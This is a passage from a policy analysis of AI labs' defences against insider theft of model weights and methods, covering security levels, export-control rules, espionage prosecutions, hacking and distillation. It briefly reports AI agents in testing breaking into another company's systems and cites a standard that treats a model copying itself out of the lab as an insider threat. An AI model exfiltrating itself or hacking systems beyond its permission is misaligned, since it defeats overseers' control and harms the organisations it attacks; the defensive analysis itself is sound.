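Checking an account owner's nationality also doesn't help a lab when someone else is using the account. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study based on interviews with about 30 experts, the research organisation RAND (2024) points out that measures against insiders also work against hackers who pose as employees or take over their devices. Thiergart and colleagues, whose SL5 standard covers defence against the most capable states, treat an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the lab as another kind of insider, and expect much the same defences to work against it.

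### What each measure prevents

The most basic measure is to give each employee only the access her job requires. Few people who work with a model need to read the file that holds its weights. Most can use an interface that runs the model and makes the weights difficult to copy, so a thief who steals their passwords does not get the weights. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have authorised access. Some thought a lab could not secure its weights unless it cut the number to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

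A lab can require staff who keep their access to get a second person's approval for sensitive actions, such as moving a copy of the weights, so that a bribed or threatened employee cannot act alone. The lab can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can use it without the other. Two people can still collude, so the US government's standard security controls, on which the SL5 standard builds, suggest rotating the pairs.

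A cap on outgoing data protects the weights even if both people are dishonest, because weights are much larger than the text a model produces. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes. A thief could copy them in about 27 minutes over an office connection of ten gigabits a second. If hardware limited everything leaving the protected system to 100 kilobytes a second, the same theft would take about 231 days, even if the thief used the whole allowance and nobody noticed.

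The cap would still let through about 17,000 words a second. That is plenty for a few hundred researchers reading answers, but about 240 AI agents producing 70 words a second each would use it up. A lab can save capacity by sending out only the model's answer and discarding its intermediate reasoning. RAND's experts had a heated debate about such caps. Some said they would hardly affect legitimate work, and others said they would be ineffective and very harmful to such work.

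The SL5 standard combines these measures in "Weight Enclaves", isolated systems that hold the weights and everything that needs direct access to them, including training and fine-tuning. Only code that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed can run there. This stops an employee from running a short program that copies the weights, but it also prevents her from experimenting freely. A researcher who studies how a network represents a concept could not explore the network in an interactive coding session. She would have to write her analysis elsewhere, submit it for testing and wait for the results.

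Separate rooms and networks make it harder to steal information without copying a file, for example by photographing a screen or recording a meeting. Under the standard, the network for the most sensitive models has no connection to the internet, and every computer on it sits in a "Red Zone", a windowless, soundproofed area built to the rules for US intelligence facilities. Nobody may bring in a phone, camera or microphone, although an employee can still remember what she saw.

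### Knowledge that no enclave can hold

A training method may fit in a few lines of code or a short conversation, so a cap on outgoing data does little to protect it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work to such methods and identifies 44 ways of stealing them. It mainly recommends dividing knowledge of them into compartments, so that few people know the whole of an important method and each person learns only what they need.

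The first two of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' five protection levels mostly extend ordinary company security. The third adds formal classification of research and controls against insiders. At the top two, a lab might have to restrict remote work, travel and communication. These restrictions would disrupt research more than securing the weights would, because they would apply to the methods behind a model, which many researchers need to discuss. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave it to each organisation to decide which insights justify the disruption.

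### RAND's levels and the SL5 standard

RAND's 2024 study defined five security levels by the attackers a system should be able to resist. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system should resist | Examples of added measures that affect staff |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access limited to what the job requires; basic training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate-effort attacks | Weights kept on servers, never on staff devices |
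| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Fewer people with access; interfaces that hinder copying; approval by several people |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data; occasional integrity tests of employees |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Fully isolated network for weights not in production use; supervised access for everyone |

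RAND's security levels first address insider threats at SL3. A lab at SL2 could have excellent defences against ordinary hackers and still be vulnerable to its own staff, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks at that level. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about higher levels, especially over measures that would damage productivity and collaboration. In 2024 RAND judged that no lab could yet reach SL5.

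The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants labs to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029, and to activate the protections within six months of deciding to. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to its standard, though the Task Force says this does not imply endorsement. The standard's first draft, from March 2026, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. Each lab decides which models are dangerous or valuable enough to need this protection.

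The standard assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, based on what the holder can access. Staff at all levels complete a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances. Those at the third level and above must report foreign contacts, and those at the fourth and fifth must also notify the lab of travel. The fifth level is for custodians of the weights, who also accept restrictions that apply after they leave. The lab rescreens them every 13 months, and staff at the lowest level every 18 months.

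A custodian from Ohio and one from Nanjing would follow the same rules. Both would have to report foreign ties, which would take the custodian from Nanjing more time.

This standard would be very expensive to apply widely. Only people at the fifth level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. At the hypothetical lab with 1,000 technical staff, 700 people use unreleased models, test them for dangerous abilities or handle weights. If all those models needed SL5 protection and only the 100 people who handle weights were at the fifth level, the other 600 would need constant escorts. The lab would have to clear many more people to that level or reserve SL5 protection for one or two models.

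The SL5 Task Force also doubts that private vetting can be good enough against a major intelligence service. A revised version of its screening rule, *Personnel Screening*, describes two possible alternatives, an industry-run system and a formal partnership with the government. The Task Force considers the partnership more reliable, but it could make access depend on nationality again, because the US government normally grants security clearances only to citizens. A lab that relied on clearances to protect its model weights could end up denying most of its foreign researchers access to those weights.

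### What the labs say they do

OpenAI gave its most detailed recent account of its internal security after AI agents it was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, says that OpenAI has isolated risky research work from the internet and reduced "standing privileges", the permissions that an account holds all the time. The company has also tried to ensure that one compromised program cannot by itself open a route to other internal networks. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, likewise writes in a blog post, *The Defender's Window*, that the company is designing its systems so that several independent controls would have to fail at once before a catastrophe could happen.

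These changes are mainly meant to contain models, but they also limit what a dishonest employee can do with one account. OpenAI does not say in either post how many people can access its weights or whether copying them requires a second person's approval.

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced two-person authorisation for access to model weights and preliminary limits on data leaving the systems that hold them. In the filing for its stock-market listing in November 2026, it warned investors that people apply for its jobs under false identities and that state-backed actors could pressure employees after they join.

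*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report from that month on several labs' practices. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for roles monitoring its own staff, and told the newspaper that it uses strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

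Google applies its Facade detector to staff of every nationality, but its published account of the system does not cover who may access the weights of its Gemini models.

These statements show that the labs are using many of the measures that RAND and the Task Force recommend. But outsiders cannot tell from the statements which security level any lab has reached, because a lab can truthfully say it has "access controls" whether ten or a thousand people can copy its weights.

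### Complaints about wide access at OpenAI

In a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express in November 2026, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said staff had warned its leaders for years about weak internal security. OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, and anyone with access could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and disorder once gave it some protection, but an AI agent can now search all of it. The company also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. Three people said employees often modified the isolated environments in which they tested new models, and that these changes were not always checked for security flaws.

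OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain the model weights or the whole of its code. It said it now reviews its internal tools regularly. In August it reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources.

Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI may protect its weights well while leaving much of its technical knowledge open to hundreds of employees. The former employees' complaints are anonymous and partly concern past practice, so they are weak evidence of current practice. A break-in this July is better evidence. Three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to get into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached the shared repository. They did not need to recruit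 anyone, and a rule about foreign staff would not have stopped them.

Anthropic has had a similar problem. In late October the start-up Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into the company and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic described the exposed data as some business contacts and basic user account records. Days later OpenAI announced that Cathedral would help test OpenAI's defences.

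In 2025 OpenAI also dismissed members of the team that guards against leaks by staff, according to Zafar's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*, which cites The Information. But the same year it expanded "information tenting", a system in which employees may discuss a project only after the company has formally admitted them to it.

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, attributed the gaps to competition so tense that AI leaders "can’t sacrifice velocity for security". If he is right, labs will not voluntarily adopt measures that slow them down unless their rivals do too, which is an argument for a government requirement.

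### The White House accord

The accord that six AI companies signed in September 2026 does not include that requirement. Mascellino describes its four layers: controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The controls cover models' capabilities and alignment, including whether a model hacks into systems without permission. None of them limits which employees can access the weights, and the accord is voluntary.

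Reuters reported on 3 December that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Unless the drafters go beyond the accord's description of those controls, the standards will not cover staff access either. Adding it would be easy, because the auditors whom the companies must hire by the end of December could check a list of people with access to weights along with everything else they examine.

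### Objections from supporters of export tools

Good security does not satisfy a licence requirement, so Just Security still expects labs to need licences for some roles. Even a lab with perfect security would have had to cut off its foreign staff under the June order.

Another objection is that common rules slow everyone's research to stop a few people. OpenAI says its changes this summer caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", though much of that came from pausing work until it met the new requirements. Information tenting frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*.

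A lab loses more working time when its security rules cover more staff. If new procedures took 5% of everyone's time at the hypothetical lab, it would lose the work of 50 of its 1,000 technical staff. If only the 100 people who handle weights had to follow them, it would lose the work of five. Strict rules for the weights are therefore much easier to justify than strict rules for all research, but they leave training methods less protected.

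Supporters of nationality rules also object that a lab discards useful information if it ignores a foreign state's power over its citizens. The senators who wanted Chinese citizens out of the national laboratories argued that Beijing can coerce people abroad, and a lab would be unwise to assume this never happens. Technical limits reduce the harm a coerced employee can cause, but some people must be able to override those limits, and foreign ties matter when choosing them. Foreign ties also matter for two-person approval, which offers little protection if the same government can pressure both people. The lab could avoid such pairs by checking the contacts that custodians disclose, without barring anyone by nationality.

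This objection justifies asking about ties for a few powerful jobs, but not giving US citizens looser limits, since they can be bribed or hacked too.

### Combining the two

A lab can set the same limits for everyone who does a particular kind of work, then add whatever export law requires for foreign staff.

| Work | Limits for everyone | Added for foreign persons |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | Access by project, through an interface that hinders copying | No licence under the current list, unless outputs are controlled |
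| Weapons or cyber evaluations | Separate room; results visible only to the team | A licence or exemption where the results are controlled; otherwise different work |
| Raw weights | Enclave, two-person approval, cap on outgoing data | No licence unless BIS creates a control |

Applying the same limits to all staff can also reduce the number of licences a lab needs. At the invented lab, 100 people handle raw weights, 40 of them foreign. Suppose the lab moved 80 people to an interface that lets them run experiments but never shows them the weights. If the foreign share stayed the same, eight foreign employees would have direct access. If BIS then required licences for access to the weights, the lab would have to apply for eight people instead of 40. This would work only if BIS accepted that using the interface is not a release. Its older guidance on cloud computing suggests that it is not,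 but the June order did not.

If BIS made security a condition of a standing permission, it could start with measures from RAND's SL3, the first level designed to stop insiders. RAND wrote its benchmarks as guidance rather than compliance rules, so BIS would have to turn them into requirements that an auditor can check, such as a maximum number of people with direct access to the weights and a tested limit on outgoing data.

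## Which known leaks each tool would have stopped

The value of export-control tools at an AI lab depends partly on how much technology leaves through foreign employees. Nobody has published a total, and the closest substitute is a small number of criminal cases against engineers at US technology companies. Three cases that were before the courts in 2026 have records detailed enough to test the tools against. Only one of the five defendants in these cases appears to have been a foreign person under the EAR at the time.

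### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, as a software engineer in 2019. He worked on software that helped chips run AI models efficiently, and his job gave him access to confidential designs for the company's AI data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he began uploading files to a personal cloud account on 21 May 2022 and had uploaded more than 500 by 2 May 2023. The files described Google's own AI chips, the graphics chips it buys, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. None of the charges concerned model weights.

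Ding copied text from the files into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. In June 2022 a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered to make him its chief technology officer. He spent five months in China from that October and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build software for training large AI models. He did not tell Google about either company.

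Google noticed nothing until December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files to another personal account. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and on 8 December he signed a statement saying he had deleted everything. Three weeks later, Google learned that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. It locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, the first of which was 19 months old. He already had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January. Security footage showed that another employee had been scanning Ding's badge at the office while he was in China.

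The 2024 indictment does not give Ding's immigration status. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, relaying the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, and NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* report that he became a lawful permanent resident in 2021, the year before his uploads began. He was therefore no longer a foreign person by then, and Google needed no deemed-export licence to show him anything.

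Prosecutors later raised the count to more than 1,000 files. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding indictment charges Chinese national* announced that they had also added charges of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The department's *Former Google engineer found guilty* quotes his application to a Chinese talent programme, in which he promised to help China reach "the international level" in computing power.

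Judge Vince Chhabria threw out former Google engineer Ding's economic espionage convictions in August. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that nothing at trial indicated that any of Ding's colleagues in China "were affiliated with the government". Two months earlier, the judge had found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stand, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison.

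Ding is appealing. His lawyers told the jury that prosecutors had no evidence he intended to use the documents for his start-up or for China (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026). The State Department has meanwhile imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The court's view of the evidence so far is that he was an entrepreneur stealing for his own company. Technology can still reach China this way, but it is a different problem from a state agent planted in a lab.

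### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television. The television was in a conference room executives used for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man*. On 9 October federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined the company in July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He pleaded not guilty, and the court set his trial for 20 January.

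The recorder would have picked up conversation rather than files. Meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with the government, according to the Hindustan Times' *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device* (2026). OpenAI said it had no sign that the engineer improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data, and it recovered no files from the recorder's memory card. But at a hearing in late November, a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer (The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*).

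OpenAI's records helped to identify Alfozan once staff found the device. He had allegedly asked an internal tool about meeting rooms, their calendars and where executives met. Cameras had filmed him near the room, which he had no authority to enter. OpenAI then put a camera inside, which filmed him apparently checking behind the television. Prosecutors also cite prompts about building and hiding a recorder, sent from a chatbot account associated with his wife. UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, relaying Fortune, adds that someone had opened a folder named "Saudi Gov Docs", and that Alfozan had asked the internal tool about meetings with a Saudi ministry and the state AI company Humain.

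Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that Alfozan has been a permanent resident since 2020 and was close to becoming a citizen. The deemed-export rule did not cover him, nor would an order like the one Anthropic received in June.

The evidence of a foreign connection is disputed, and the case may turn out to involve no foreign government even if a jury convicts Alfozan. According to prosecutors, a member of the Saudi royal family had been trying to recruit him for an AI project, and the Saudi consulate offered to pay his whole bond. One of his lawyers denies any foreign plot and has urged people not to draw conclusions from his nationality. In November prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, although days later one of them mentioned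 the trade-secret material on his computer. Judge Alex Tse, who had refused bail in October, then released him, saying "There is no spy story that we’re talking about right now," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

### Samaneh and Soroor Ghandali and Mohammadjavad Khosravi

In February 2026 prosecutors charged three Iranian nationals living in San Jose with stealing trade secrets and obstructing justice. Samaneh Ghandali had been a hardware engineer at Google, and her sister Soroor had been an intern there. Samaneh's husband, Khosravi, worked for another chip company. The Google secrets concern the Tensor processor in Pixel phones (Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026)), so this case is about chips, not an AI lab.

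According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, Samaneh sent hundreds of Google files to messaging-platform channels, each labelled with the first name of one of the three defendants. Google's monitoring detected this in August 2023, and the company cut off her access. She then allegedly signed a false statement that she had shared nothing.

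Afterwards she and Khosravi stopped sending files and instead photographed hundreds of computer screens over several months, prosecutors say. The night before the couple flew to Iran that December, she allegedly took about 24 pictures of his work screen. The pictures were later opened in Iran on a device linked to her. No jury has yet heard the case.

Fox Business' *Silicon Valley engineers charged with stealing Google trade secrets* reports the three defendants' immigration status from the indictment. Samaneh became a US citizen in about 2018 and Khosravi became a permanent resident in about 2019, so only Soroor, who was on a student visa, was a foreign person.

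All five defendants in the three cases had foreign ties, but a rule based on immigration status would have missed four of them. To keep out all five, the government would have had to exclude naturalised citizens by country of origin. The published allegations also do not mention anyone threatening the defendants or their relatives, although fear of coercion is one of the main arguments for a ban.

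### The tools applied to the three cases

The June order's definition of a foreign person would have removed only Soroor Ghandali. A ban on all Chinese citizens would have excluded Ding, despite his green card, but not the other four. A rule admitting only US citizens would have excluded everyone except Samaneh Ghandali, whom prosecutors accuse of moving hundreds of Google's files. Because of discrimination law, a company could not safely adopt such a rule unless the government required it.

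An individual licence would probably have changed little for Ding even if he had needed one. A BIS review when Google hired him in 2019 would have come three years before his known dealings with Rongshu. BIS would have made him promise in writing not to pass the technology on, but he had already promised Google much the same in his employment contract. BIS might not have required a licence for some of the chip technology, since it left deemed exports out of parts of its October 2022 controls on China. Licensing looks more useful in Soroor's case. BIS would have scrutinised an application for an Iranian citizen, and a refusal would have closed one of the two alleged routes out of Google, provided that the Tensor designs needed a licence.

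A standing permission gives people access, so only its conditions can protect against leaks. Ding gave 5 January as his last day and booked a flight to Beijing for the 7th. Under the 2024 quantum and chip licences, Google would have had 30 days to report his departure, so it could have reported it after he landed and still complied.

A technology control plan would have failed for a similar reason. Google already limited these secrets to staff who needed them for their work, including Ding. A plan's physical security might have kept Alfozan out by limiting door access to executives and their assistants. But a plan written for foreign persons would not have listed him.

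Vetting by ties does better than any tool based on status, though its record is mixed. A reviewer could have learned that Alfozan often travelled to Saudi Arabia (20 times in five years, according to his lawyers). He is also listed as a partner at a venture capital firm in Riyadh. But many honest Saudi engineers in California must have similar ties. The State Department's substantive-contacts test would not have counted these ties, because Saudi Arabia is not under US arms restrictions.

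A check on Ding in 2019 could not have found a job offer from 2022. A yearly check might have found his five months in China and his meetings with investors, and so ended the uploads early. Looking for ties to Zhisuan would not have helped, because the earliest date the indictment gives for the company's existence is four weeks after the main uploads stopped. The Ghandali case involves a husband at another chip company, a tie that no test of foreign influence looks for. Prosecutors say Google's secrets ended up on his work device.

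Access logs have the best record of the seven tools, but mostly as evidence. Google's systems had recorded Ding's uploads, but nobody checked those records. If investigators had searched his full history on 8 December, when they already suspected him, they would have found the thefts three weeks sooner. That could have mattered because NDTV Profit reports that he downloaded the stolen material to his own computer less than two weeks before he left.

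Google's Facade detector is poorly suited to catching someone like Ding, who was reading documents from his own field. A crude rule, such as an alert whenever a work laptop sends files to a personal cloud account, might have worked better, though it would raise many false alarms. In Samaneh Ghandali's case, Google caught the file transfers after hundreds of files had been taken, and the couple allegedly switched to photographs, which a file-transfer log does not record.

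The common staff-wide rules that protect model weights would not have stopped these leaks, since no one is accused of taking weights. A cap of 100 kilobytes a second could delay a theft of weights for months, but if Ding's first 500 files averaged one megabyte each, they would have passed through it in under an hour and a half. Simpler measures fit these cases better, such as blocking uploads from work laptops to personal accounts, showing sensitive documents only on systems that prevent copying, and searching executive meeting rooms for bugs. Fox Business reports that Google began blocking uploads to Telegram from its laptops in 2025. Phone-free rooms would also prevent photographs, but few companies would make all their chip engineers work in them.

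### Hacking and surveillance

Outsiders can get the same information without recruiting anyone, as the break-ins at OpenAI in July 2026 and at Anthropic in October showed. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from staff discussions. RAND's 2024 study of model weights lists 38 ways to steal them, including stolen passwords and compromised suppliers as well as bribery.

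None of these three break-ins is known to have reached model weights. The July one still looks worse than the insider cases, because the security researchers reached OpenAI's shared code repository through a few accounts, while Ding spent almost a year uploading 500 documents. Two of the three intruders were security firms that did not want to keep what they found. State hackers would have had the same openings and a good reason to stay quiet, so the known cases are probably a poor guide to the total number of break-ins.

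A ban on foreign staff protects against hackers in other countries only by leaving them fewer accounts to steal. Limiting what each account can open helps much more, especially when the limits cover everyone.

Spies can also watch employees outside the office. In November 2026 prosecutors announced charges against Igor D'iu, a Russian accused of crossing the Mexican border illegally that summer to spy on a technology and defence company in Palo Alto. His handlers told him to find its employees in a nearby coffee shop and photograph their laptop screens, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian spy stalked, photographed Silicon Valley tech defense company workers, feds say* (2026). They also had him leave his own laptop near the company so they could use it remotely to try to collect information from staff. The company was a target because it helped Ukraine, and an AI lab with defence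 contracts might be one too. A privacy screen, or a rule against opening sensitive work in public, would do more to prevent this than any check on who the employees are.

### Distillation

The largest published figures for any route are for distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000.

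The accounts averaged roughly 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer might well reach. A lab that examines accounts one at a time would struggle to tell them from those of ordinary customers. To detect them, a lab has to look for many accounts with the same payment method, similar questions or the same network.

These figures are not directly comparable with the insider cases. Sixteen million answers can teach a rival model to write code or solve problems in a similar way, but they do not contain a data centre's design or a company's research plans. The count also measures the size of the attempt, not how much the rival models improved.

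Rules about foreign staff have no effect on distillation. The June order also covered foreign customers, so it nominally applied to distillation. But the labs had already used false accounts to get around Anthropic's refusal to serve China, and they could have evaded a nationality rule the same way if it relied on what customers said about themselves. Limits on bulk use and better checks on who is paying are more promising.

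### Published research

Much of the most valuable knowledge in AI left the labs legally. For example, Google researchers described the transformer, the network design behind almost all large language models, in a 2017 paper that anyone can read, including foreign competitors.

Developers have also published finished models. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to China's army had adapted a version of Llama, which Meta had released for download, into a chatbot for military use. None of the tools for staff would have stopped this, because the researchers didn't need an insider to get the model.

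No good figure exists for how much Chinese labs owe to Western papers. US national laboratories have written thousands of papers with Chinese institutions, which shows that a lot of research is shared this way, but those papers cover every science and their authors meant them to be read. The leading US AI labs now keep most of their training methods secret, so for new work, papers matter less and the theft of secrets matters more.

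### The tools compared

In the table, the ban, the control plan, the licence and the standing permission cover only foreign persons, as they would under current rules. The last column covers security measures for all staff, including any that the government makes a condition of a standing permission.

| Leak | Ban | Control plan | Vetting by ties | Access logs | Individual licence | Standing permission | Same security for all |
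|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding: chip and data-centre designs | No | No | Might have shortened it | Recorded it; Google looked late | No | No | Probably reduced it |
| Alfozan: recorded meetings (alleged) | No | No | Perhaps | Helped to identify him | No | No | Perhaps, with a locked room |
| Ghandalis and Khosravi: phone-chip designs (alleged) | One person of three | One of three at most | Perhaps | Caught transfers, not photographs | One of three, if refused | No | Partly |
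| Hacking | No | A little | No | Partly | No | No | Partly; the main defence |
| Spying on staff in public | No | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Distillation | Only if it covers customers, who can lie | No | No | Only if the lab compares customer accounts | No | No | No |
| Published research | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |

### How far the evidence goes

Five defendants are too few to show that foreign persons are safer than other staff. Suppose foreign persons made up 40% of a company's engineers, as at the invented lab, and were as likely as their colleagues to end up in court. About a third of the time, at most one of five defendants would be a foreign person. Three of these five are also from one family, so the effective sample is even smaller.

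A supporter of export controls could argue that few visa holders appear in these cases because companies keep them away from controlled technology, leaving them little to steal. The deemed-export rule would then look useless even though it was preventing leaks. This may be true in some parts of the chip industry, but it is less convincing for AI labs, because the control list has no entry for model weights or training methods. Another explanation is that engineers tend to gain both seniority and green cards over their careers, so the people with access to the best secrets are less likely to be on visas.

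These three cases are also a selected sample of leaks. Google appears in two, perhaps because it monitors staff more closely than most companies and is more willing to call the FBI. Prosecutors have reason to prefer cases with a foreign connection, while an engineer who takes files to an American competitor is more likely to face a civil suit. A researcher who returns home with a memorized training method may leave no evidence.

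Nobody has counted the thefts that these tools deterred, and the punishments are little help in estimating the number. Ding received a sentence of a year less a day when the standard range was zero to six months. Chenguang Gong, an engineer who stole missile-detection technology from a company in southern California, received 46 months (U.S. Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*). Labs could provide better evidence by reporting, without names, how many insider cases they find each year, each person's immigration status, and which control revealed the case.

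## What restrictions cost in researchers

A lab that keeps foreign researchers away from a model loses the work they would have done on it. It can also lose the researchers themselves, who may resign or never apply. Both losses depend on how many staff are foreign persons, but no leading lab publishes that number. Most studies instead count people who were born or educated abroad, many of whom now have US passports or green cards.

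### Foreign-born, foreign-educated and foreign persons

The most quoted figure comes from CSET's *Voices of Innovation*, which found that 70% of 217 leading AI researchers at US institutions were foreign-born or foreign-educated, including 50 from China, 14 from India and ten from the United Kingdom. CSET identified the researchers using papers and citations from 2010 to 2021. Its definition is broad enough to include someone born in Ohio who took a doctorate at Oxford, or someone who left Beijing in 1985 and has been a US citizen for decades. CSET makes no claim about anyone's immigration status. Most of the 217 were late in their careers or retired, and about three-quarters had worked at universities, so they are a poor match for the staff of an AI lab.

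In 2020 the think tank MacroPolo used a different measure, treating the country of a person's first degree as their country of origin. It sampled 675 authors with papers at the 2019 NeurIPS conference, a leading AI conference. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that 31% of those then working at US institutions had taken their first degree in the United States, 27% in China, and 11% each in India and Europe. This measure can undercount or overcount Chinese citizens, because it counts a Chinese citizen who went to MIT at 18 as American and a naturalised US citizen who studied at Tsinghua as Chinese.

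MacroPolo repeated the exercise for the 2022 conference. The share of authors working at US institutions had fallen from 59% to 42%, and China's share had risen from 11% to 28%. These are shares of a worldwide total, so the US share could have fallen without the United States losing any researchers.

Just Security credits MacroPolo with a more recent finding that 72% of China-educated AI researchers now work at US institutions, but this figure is doubtful. *America's Big Lead in AI Research Is Built on Importing Researchers* (Ma, Sheehan and Zwetsloot, 2020) gives the same number, on a web page that is dated June 2020 but describes a conference held in 2024. The share was 56% in the 2019 sample, and by 2022 more of these researchers were choosing to stay in China. That trend would have had to reverse sharply for the share to reach 72%.

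### The share who would be affected

Visa records are closer to the legal category. *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank EIG, estimates that people on H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers, make up 4.3% of the US AI workforce. That figure is too low for a frontier lab because it leaves out people on other visas and recent graduates working on student visas, and because it covers a workforce of between 50,000 and 200,000 people, most of whom work elsewhere.

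The labs' demand for H-1B workers is growing quickly. Business Today (2026) reports that Anthropic's certified applications rose from 10 in the second quarter of 2025 to 59 a year later, and OpenAI's from 20 to 63. An application is an early step towards a visa, so these figures don't show how many people the labs hired.

A rough estimate for a lab has to combine the two kinds of evidence. If 60% to 70% of its researchers came from abroad, and between a quarter and a half of those do not yet have a green card, then 15% to 35% of its researchers are foreign persons. The second assumption is a guess, although annual limits for each country can make Chinese and Indian applicants wait years for a green card. The invented lab, at 40%, is slightly above this range.

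### Studies of earlier restrictions

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in 2018 to stop Chinese economic espionage, and dropped the name in early 2022. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin et al., 2022) reports that the initiative openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and prosecuted about two dozen, mostly over undisclosed links with Chinese institutions. One of the best known was Gang Chen, an MIT engineer whose research group broke up after his arrest. Prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later.

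Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022. They found that 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. But 89% still wanted to contribute to US leadership in science. The sample was not random, and frightened people may have been more likely to respond, so Xie and colleagues warn that the results may exaggerate the harm.

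Xie and colleagues also used the affiliations on 2.3 million papers to track scientists who moved back to China. The yearly number of returning scientists was three to five times its 2005–2010 level by 2018, and five to six times that level by 2021 in most fields, including engineering and computer science. The rise began long before the China Initiative, and the study had no comparison group, so it cannot establish how much of the later increase the Initiative caused. They add that those who returned were a very small part of the Chinese-American scientific workforce.

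The best-designed study examines the investigations into scientists' undisclosed foreign funding that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) began in 2018. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared 35,140 US life scientists who had published with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 whose foreign co-authors were all from other countries. It measured how each group's output changed after 2018. If the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the gap that opened between them is the effect of the investigations.

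Scientists with Chinese co-authors published 2.1% fewer life-science papers relative to the comparison group, and their papers received about 10% fewer citations. The decline began in 2019, so the pandemic cannot explain all of it, though China's long border closure may have contributed later. By July 2021 the NIH had disclosed investigations of 214 scientists, fewer than one for every 160 in the affected group, so most of the loss must have come from scientists who were not investigated. In interviews, scientists mentioned lost funding, fewer students from China and being reluctant to start projects with Chinese colleagues. The evidence that affected scientists also left the country more often is only suggestive.

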